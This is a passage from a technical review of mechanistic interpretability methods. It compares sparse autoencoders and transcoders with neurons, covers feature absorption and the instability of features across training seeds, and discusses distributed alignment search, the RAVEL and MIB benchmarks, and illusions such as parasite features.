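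output = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

For a fixed set of 32 active latents, the first term can respond to at most 32 input directions, while a real MLP can respond to many more. The *skip* term, W_skip x, supplies some of the missing response. Fuzzing is the test with marked tokens described earlier.

| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
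|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

A transcoder without the skip term scored nearly as high on fuzzing in Pythia 160M (85.4%), but it raised the model's loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. So the better predictions come from the skip term, which uses a dense matrix that nobody has broken down into readable parts.

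*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a model whose true directions are known, because each of its MLPs applies TopK to its own neurons. The transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration. This is a little surprising, since the SAE's input is the same vector it has to reconstruct, and the true directions would have been a valid solution for it. But an MLP of this kind has exactly the form of a transcoder, so the test suits transcoders better than a test on an ordinary model would.

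### The early comparisons with neurons

Two studies in 2023 persuaded many researchers to use latents instead of neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on its MLP activations. One member of the team rated the interpretability of 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. He examined examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, so he couldn't even guess what the typical neuron represented.

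Automatic tests also suggested that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic's Claude was given a description of a unit and predicted which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. One latent detected DNA sequences, which made up only a tiny part of what activated the most similar neuron.

These differences are large, and the comparison correctly used neuron activations measured after the nonlinearity. Its main limitation is that the model is tiny and has an ungated MLP.

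Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and scored descriptions by simulation. In the early layers, the latents scored higher than the stream's own axes, random directions, principal components and independent components. By layer 4 the independent components scored about as well as the latents, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. The scores were also modest in absolute terms, with the first five latents in layer 1 scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

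The latents did better in a causal test. Cunningham and colleagues had a model choose which of two names completes a sentence, and replaced some of its latent values with those from a run on another sentence. They had to replace fewer latents than principal components to change the prediction by a given amount.

But the residual stream's axes aren't neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no more readable than random directions. On MLP activations, they reported "mixed success". Many latents were more readable than neurons, but so many were dead that there were sometimes fewer live latents than neurons.

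They also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions were about as readable as large ones. So the fact that dictionaries score better than neurons doesn't show that the layer has more features than dimensions, as superposition claims.

### What reconstruction leaves out

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly, and the model performs worse when it runs on the rebuilt ones. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiment, replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the rebuilt ones raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides, and one with 131,072 latents and a different penalty recovered 94.5%.

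A dictionary can recover a high percentage of the loss and still make the model substantially worse. Suppose zeroing a layer raises the loss from 3 to 10. A dictionary that recovers 98% of that increase leaves the loss at 3.14, and a model with that loss may take far less training than the original. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues for measuring the damage in *effective compute*, the compute needed to train a model to the same loss. One reply objects that a dictionary can be useful despite a large penalty, and that the conversion to compute is hard to do well.

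The share of variance that a dictionary explains is also a weak test. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that replacing each activation vector with the centre of its cluster explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs do. A cluster centre isn't a sum of features, so a similar score for an SAE is little evidence that activations are sums of features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE that reconstructs its inputs well has found the right directions. They placed 3,200 synthetic features on random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents.

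- When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered almost none, while still explaining about 67% of the variance.
- When some features were much rarer than others, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

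This is a harsh test. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical false reading is √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45, so features packed this tightly would be hard for a real network to use. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the data contained the information, and explained variance did not reveal that the other designs had missed it.

Wider dictionaries reduce the error a little, and skip transcoders degraded performance less than SAEs in every model tested. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains the dictionary to preserve the model's final output, so that its latents represent whatever affects predictions. Including the error term in a circuit keeps the circuit accurate, but the term has no known interpretation.

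### Splitting, absorption and composition

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call *splitting*. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, one each for letters in base64, digits in base64 and base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit latent correctly made another digit less likely to come next, since the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Splitting can therefore reveal real details, and it does little harm if the narrower latents are easy to recognise.

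*Absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues identified, is more serious. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", at right angles to each other and each with a strength of 1. An SAE can represent "short" in two ways:

| Latents | Active on "short" | L1 penalty ÷ λ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for "starts with S", one for "short" alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
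| One for both features together | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Training pushes the SAE toward the second row. The "starts with S" latent still activates on "snake" and "sugar", but it must not activate on "short", because the reconstruction would then include that feature twice. Someone who reads the latent's top examples will conclude that it detects words starting with S and won't notice the exception.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but not when one occurred only together with another. They then found the effect in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words starting with S failed to activate on "short" and a latent for the word "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only about a fifth as much as the S latent's with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised probe.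 But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had almost no effect when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

This is convincing evidence that the SAE had moved the feature into another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption matters most when people use a latent to detect something such as deception, because the latent may not activate on the cases that have a more specific latent.

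Changing the width or the sparsity wasn't enough to prevent absorption, and Paulo and colleagues found about as much of it in transcoders. Matryoshka SAEs might fix this because the smallest of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activations alone, so its broad latents can't rely on narrower ones to cover the exceptions. But they also did badly in Korznikov and colleagues' test, which had no hierarchy of broad and narrow features, so they may fix absorption without finding the right directions in general.

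Sparsity can also merge independent features. With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two of them have to be active each time. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time.

### Is there a correct list?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They tested the last two properties.

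One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to insert latents from a larger SAE into it. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error adds new information, while one that raises it repeats information the smaller SAE already represented. In one such experiment, many latents lowered the error. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and the closest match in an SAE with 768 latents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29.

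Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first to see whether the first SAE's latents divide further. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the original latents are only partly combinations of simpler ones.

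Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width is correct and that users should try several for each task. This is reasonable advice for finding a useful direction, but it means that the number of directions in a dictionary can't be treated as a count of the model's features.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Early evidence on uniqueness was encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two transformers with different random seeds, and the median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports similar results from two seeds.

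Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them in Pythia 160M, and two with 131,072 latents each shared 30% in Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

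Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while widening the dictionary or having more latents active reduced it. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, which partly explains why earlier studies found better agreement. Latents that appeared in only one SAE tended to have worse descriptions, but some had excellent ones. So a clear description doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

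In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any. That average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary.

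Removing the unstable latents also did much less harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower activity. The descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that the runs find the same subspace but different axes within it, much as PCA doesn't determine the axes when two variances are equal. The subspace has an effective dimension of around 450 to 500 out of 768, so even two unrelated subspaces of this size would overlap a lot. A classifier trained to recognise the unstable directions of one run worked about as well on another, which is stronger evidence than the overlap.

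To get a more stable dictionary, they also pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained almost as much variance. Adding data alone may not have the same effect, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good performance doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

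### Readable latents from random networks

If latents describe what a network has learned, SAEs should produce worse ones for a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, trained an SAE on the result, and found that its latents mostly detected single tokens or made little sense.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of ordinary models and of models with random weights, then scored descriptions of 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. The two kinds of model often had similar scores, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

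This may happen because even a random network gives the word "file" much the same vector each time, and a latent for "file" is easy to describe. Such a latent accurately describes the random network, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activate each latent. This number grew in later layers of the trained networks, while latents in the random ones still activated on only one or a few tokens.

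Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, "soft" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The soft version scored close to ordinary SAEs on readability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting a concept from one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

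But the soft version is far from random. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component of 0.6, which is large in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's stream, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only 0.02. The fully fixed versions are a better test, and they did clearly worse in most respects. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85%, and with a fixed decoder the score for editing facts was around 0.6. They came close on predicting concepts, probably because, among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

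*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares results like these to a brain scan of a dead salmon. The fish seemed to respond to pictures of people because the analysis lacked a proper statistical correction. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, and a random network is one of the easiest to try.

### The missing comparison with neurons

The other obvious alternative is the model's own neurons. Paulo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that latents score much better than neurons on automatic descriptions, even against only the most active neurons in each layer. That advantage is probably real, but such scores can also be high for a random network, so they are a poor measure of which units the model uses. Arora and colleagues found that neurons did as well as SAE latents in tests on circuits, which measure causal effects.

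Arora and colleagues also point out that recent work on circuits hardly ever includes MLP activations as a baseline. For example, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents can write to several later layers. They compared these with neurons chosen by activation size, but didn't run their own gradient-based tracing on neurons, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the dictionary and how much from the better way of choosing units. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary method with neurons.

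The 2023 ratings can't replace it, because models have changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may represent more features without making the activations less sparse, and that mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity by design.

A fair comparison of neurons and dictionary features would use the same layer, attribution method and describer for both, and would count the dictionary's reconstruction error against it. Neurons have no such error, and nobody has to retrain them to check whether the same ones reappear. In the residual stream, a dictionary has a weaker baseline to beat, because the stream's own axes are hardly better than random ones.

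## Finding the subspace that carries a named variable

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, but a researcher often wants to find only one variable, such as whether a subject is plural. With labelled examples, we can search directly for a direction that separates plural subjects from singular ones, or for one that changes the verb when we edit it. The two searches can find different directions.

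### Mean differences and linear probes

The quickest method is the difference of means, which here is the average activation vector for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones. A linear probe instead learns a vector w and a constant b such that w · x + b is positive when the activation vector x comes from a plural subject and negative when it comes from a singular one.

Suppose a plural subject adds (1, 0) to a layer's activation vector, while sentence length adds a varying multiple of (0.6, 0.8). If singular and plural sentences have the same average length, the difference between their mean activations is (1, 0). But projecting onto (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 times the length multiple, which makes the reading noisy. A good probe uses (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the length direction, so length doesn't affect its reading. The mean difference is therefore better for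 finding what the network adds for a plural subject, while the probe is better for detecting whether the subject is plural. If plural sentences tend to be longer, the mean difference will also include some of the length direction.

Neither method shows whether the network uses the information. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one neuron is added to a language model. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing weights. The new model therefore behaves exactly like the old one, but a probe can read gender perfectly from the added neuron.

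### Distributed alignment search

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a subspace by its effect on the output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm that the network might follow, and choose one of its variables.
2. Choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
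3. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation vectors at one layer and position.
4. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the axes.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated vector with the source's.
6. Rotate back and let the network finish its run on the base.
7. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's own weights stay fixed.
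8. After training, count how often the network's output matches the prediction. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or interchange accuracy for short.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂  
output is true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks that both are 1. Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input be (1, 1). If we take the first variable from the source, the algorithm predicts "true". In the network, the base gives h = (−0.34, 0.94) and the source gives h = (0.60, 1.28). Replacing only the base's h₁ with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

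The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo that rotation, the first coordinate is x₁. Swapping it and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). These coordinates add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

With two binary inputs, there are 16 pairs of base and source. After the rotation, the swap works on all 16. Swapping h₁, an axis that mixes both inputs, still works on 15, an interchange accuracy of 94%. Accuracy can therefore be high for the wrong axis if few of the test pairs would reveal the mistake.

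### Equality and entailment

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on sequences of four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is "true" if w = x and y = z, or if neither equality holds. The natural algorithm checks each equality and compares the two results.

With a layer of 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for both checks in the first layer with an interchange accuracy of 100%, where guessing gives about 50%. Alignments limited to whole neurons did much worse. The best group found by searching sets of neighbouring neurons scored 60%, and the neurons nearest to the learned subspaces scored 73%.

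This comparison somewhat favours DAS over neurons. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the right ones to be adjacent, and the neurons nearest to a learned subspace may not be the best set either. The DAS scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Still, the gap is large, and the comparison uses the network's actual neurons.

The second experiment used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. DAS again reached 100%, this time in layer 9, with one variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation. The nearest alignment that used whole axes scored 51%. However, those axes are entries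 of BERT's residual stream, so the result is little evidence about MLP neurons.

Geiger and colleagues then checked whether each subspace held a relation. In the equality network, they couldn't find a part of the "w = x" subspace that stored the identity of w (interchange accuracy was about 50%). In BERT, they could split the subspace for the relation between the two words into one part for each word, with an interchange accuracy of 98%. So BERT's subspace seems to store the two words, from which later layers can work out the relation. The first test couldn't distinguish this from storing the relation itself, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them.

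### Learning how large the subspace is

DAS needs somebody to choose k. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, that could mean up to 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced *Boundless DAS*, which learns k along with the rotation. Instead of swapping a coordinate completely or not at all, it swaps a fraction of it. For a subspace that starts at the first coordinate, the fraction for coordinate i is roughly:

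sigmoid((b − i)/β)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and b is the learned boundary. If b is 4 and β is 1, the method swaps 88% of coordinate 2 and 12% of coordinate 6. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundary until each coordinate is either swapped completely or left unchanged.

Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. They tested four algorithms:

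- Check whether the price is above the lower limit, and leave the rest to the final step.
- Check both limits separately and combine the results.
- Find the midpoint of the range and measure the price's distance from it.
- Store the whole range as one variable and compare the price with it at the end.

The first two algorithms reached an interchange accuracy of about 85% or more, as high as Alpaca's own accuracy. The other two peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. The first algorithm is the second with one variable left out, so the two are compatible. The result therefore favours separate checks of the limits over the midpoint and the stored range, but it doesn't rule out algorithms that nobody tried.

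A search can fail even when the learned subspace is large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic. The learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, but interchange accuracy was only 1.6% (1 of 64 test pairs) in one version of the model and 12.5% (8 of 64) in another. This could mean that the model has no such variable, or that it stores the variable somewhere else. *PLOT* (2026) points out that each DAS search covers only one location, so finding the right one may require many searches.

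### RAVEL

An edit that changes the right answer may change others too. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that measures both effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose we want the subspace for a city's continent. We take that subspace from a run on "Tokyo" and copy it into a run on "Paris". The model should now put Paris in Asia, but should still answer that people there speak French. The final score is an average:

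score = (share of target attributes that change correctly + share of other attributes that stay the same) ÷ 2

Huang and colleagues ran the test on the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, at the last token of each name. Some methods selected a subspace of the stream to swap, while the *mask* selected from the stream's original axes.

| What they swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
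| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Stream axes chosen by a mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the target and would always preserve everything else. Principal components and SAE latents scored slightly lower. The best method scored only 10 to 16 points above that baseline, and its subspace used about 4% of the dimensions.

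The ranking partly reflects how much information each method was given. DAS and the masks were trained directly on the outcome of swaps. For the SAE and the principal components, a classifier selected the units that best predicted an attribute, but the network may not use the information that a classifier can decode.

Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with every supervised method. This suggests that the model itself links these attributes. If so, no choice of axes would give a perfect score.

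### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by using the same kind of trained mask to select stream axes, principal components or SAE latents, and compared all three with DAS. Each cell shows the interchange accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. The first two columns come from multiple-choice science questions, and the other two from two-digit addition.

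| | Answer letter, Llama 3.1 | Position of the answer, Llama 3.1 | Carried one, Llama 3.1 | Carried one, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Mask over stream axes | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Mask over principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |

DAS has the highest average in three of the four columns, but its lead over the stream's axes is small. The SAE latents are no better than those axes on average and clearly worse on the science questions. Mueller and colleagues summarize these results by saying that SAE features are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any entry of any vector in the model, so the result doesn't concern MLP neurons.

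The high scores for arbitrary axes are weak evidence that individual stream axes mean anything, because a mask can select a large number of them. Even for a random direction, the half of the axes with its largest entries accounts for about 93% of its squared length. Swapping those axes moves most of the direction along with much other information, and the swap still succeeds if that other information doesn't matter for the question. Mueller and colleagues found that swapping the entire vector was enough in some layers.

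### From a subspace to 28 neurons

A subspace can also help us find neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving six steps around it.

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. At the last token, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, accuracy fell by about 80 points for swapping the starting month and reached 100% for swapping the answer. So the model seems to combine the starting month and the number of months in this MLP.

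They then copied the answer's subspace between tasks. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model output "February", the fourteenth month counting past December. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases and never made the model output a month. Llama apparently adds 6 and 8 first, then converts 14 into a month.

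The circle of months is easy to find in every layer at the token that names the month. At the last token, where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues couldn't find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete. The circle is an example of a clear pattern that a particular computation, here the addition, doesn't use.

To find the neurons behind the addition, they measured how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in the answer's subspace. Here R is a matrix whose k columns are at right angles and span the subspace:

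ω = |Rᵀd| ÷ |d|

A random output vector would have an ω of about 0.06, since the addition subspace has 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons had an ω above 0.4. Setting those 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping only those 28 in layer 18 left accuracy at 86%. The neurons selected for the other three tasks were all among the 28, except for one selected for the hours task.

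The neurons fall into groups that represent the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a position. Each neuron writes to the circle that matches its pattern of activity. Two neurons represent whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model puts more probability on neighbouring answers. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that reads one of the two numbers and another weighted sum that reads the other number.

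In this case, neurons and subspaces look less like competing choices. Each neuron has a describable job, but the sum on a given circle depends on several neurons together, and the natural unit for that sum is a plane. Most of the 28 neurons can also be found without any learned subspace. The gradient-based ranking that Shilov and colleagues used also recovered 20 of the 26 neurons for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. The subspaces added an explanation of what the neurons write.

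Other studies give very different counts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) assigned an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B to circuits for particular digits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, and found that the three circuits overlap most at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. These numbers depend on the threshold each study uses for counting a neuron. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold leaves out neurons for the longer periods, because most of the errors with only 28 neurons came from adding two large numbers.

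### When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that DAS can produce an illusion. Suppose a layer has two entries. The first is −1 for one type of input and 1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but the output would change if it rose to 1. The base input gives (−1, 0) and the source input gives (1, 0).

Swapping the first entry gives (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output. Swapping the second leaves (−1, 0) unchanged. But swapping the component along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1), which changes the output, because the difference in the first entry now changes the second as well. It looks as though the network stores the input's type along this direction and uses it, although nothing in the network connects the two entries.

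Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that using an ignored direction doesn't make an explanation wrong. A network may write a feature along (1, 1)/√2 even if the next layer reads only the second entry. The ignored first entry is still part of how the network represents the feature. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that Wu's group also argued that the explanation remains useful as long as it lets us predict and control the model. Both sides have a point, and in this small example it is easy to tell whether the feature is real. If it is, the second entry varies on ordinary inputs, and swapping that entry alone changes the output.

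Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem can arise whenever the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that changes the output are unrelated in the model's own computation, even if the first is useful and the second is active. They call the result of linking the two directions a *parasite feature*.

One test was to find a subspace in the language model Pythia-1B that carries an invented rule no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. A rotation alone had some effect, and adding an arbitrary linear map on two of the rotated coordinates produced a strong effect.

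The arithmetic of the illusion shows why that step helps. When the two directions are at right angles and we swap one rotated coordinate, the push along the second direction is at most half the gap between the two types of input, as in the example above, where the gap was 2 and the push was 1. A linear map can also stretch the axes, which removes this limit.

Sutter and colleagues' second test used the carried one in two-digit addition, a variable from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Rotations had not aligned well with this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map did. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace found with that map, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. The model hardly needs this subspace to add, even though editing it changes the answer by 10.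 Sutter and colleagues caution that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the ablation doesn't settle whether the model normally uses the subspace.

They also mapped what the model outputs at each point of the two-dimensional space. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model outputs singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. For the two parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

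This makes the benchmark's scores for the carried 1 hard to interpret. Feucht and colleagues found that the same Llama model adds using circles, so it may have no separate carry variable. In that case, a method with a higher score is just better at joining unrelated directions.

### Activations that never occur naturally

The illusion works by creating an activation vector that ordinary inputs don't produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly create such vectors. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. This can happen with any set of axes, including neurons, unless the natural activations fill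 a box whose sides line up with those axes.

Mean differences have this problem too. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, inputs of type A give the activation vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of type B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A neuron in the next layer computes:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The neuron's activation is 0 for all four natural vectors. Adding the mean difference to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the activation to 0.5. The network now classifies the input as type A, but only because of a neuron that never activates on real examples of A. A researcher who checks only the output would think the edit had worked as intended.

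Unnatural activations are sometimes harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a reading, moving it from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if it never normally reaches 5. But an edit that is harmless in one context can change the output in another, and nobody can test every context.

Grant and colleagues found that activations edited using mean differences, SAE reconstructions or Boundless DAS differed clearly from natural ones. As a partial remedy, they added a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, they averaged natural activations in which the variables already had the values intended after the swap, and penalised the edited vector's distance from that average. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, subspaces trained this way also worked better on types of input left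 out of training.

This is a sensible addition to DAS, but it may not catch every parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues point out that the edited vector can resemble activations the model naturally produces on other inputs, so it need not look unusual.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even perfect interchange accuracy may not identify the algorithm a network uses. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many algorithms compute XOR from simpler logical steps, and they tested two on the network. They found 159 ways to match the steps to groups of neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

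Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons made the problem worse, raising the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer matches, probably because they had less spare capacity, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce the number further.

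These matches used groups of whole neurons without any rotation, so avoiding learned subspaces wouldn't solve the problem. The tasks are unusually small, though. With only two binary inputs, few swaps are possible, so wrong algorithms have few chances to fail. Language tasks allow many more swaps, but they also have vastly more candidate algorithms and subspaces.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where two formulations with different basic quantities make identical predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough for predicting or changing a model's behaviour, but finding out whether a model compares prices with two limits or with a midpoint requires tests on which the two algorithms give different results. In related theoretical work, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026)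 examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve a given match between an algorithm and a network.

### Maps that are too powerful

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace. A rotation will miss the variable if the network stores it in some other way, which is a reason to try nonlinear maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results on the part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark that tests how well methods locate named variables.

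But an earlier paper by Denis Sutter and others (2025) proved that, under some assumptions, an arbitrary nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. If every input produces a different activation vector, a flexible enough map can distinguish all the inputs. It can then arrange its coordinates so that a swap always produces the activation vector of some input with the predicted output. The map then performs the computation that the experiment was supposed to find in the network.

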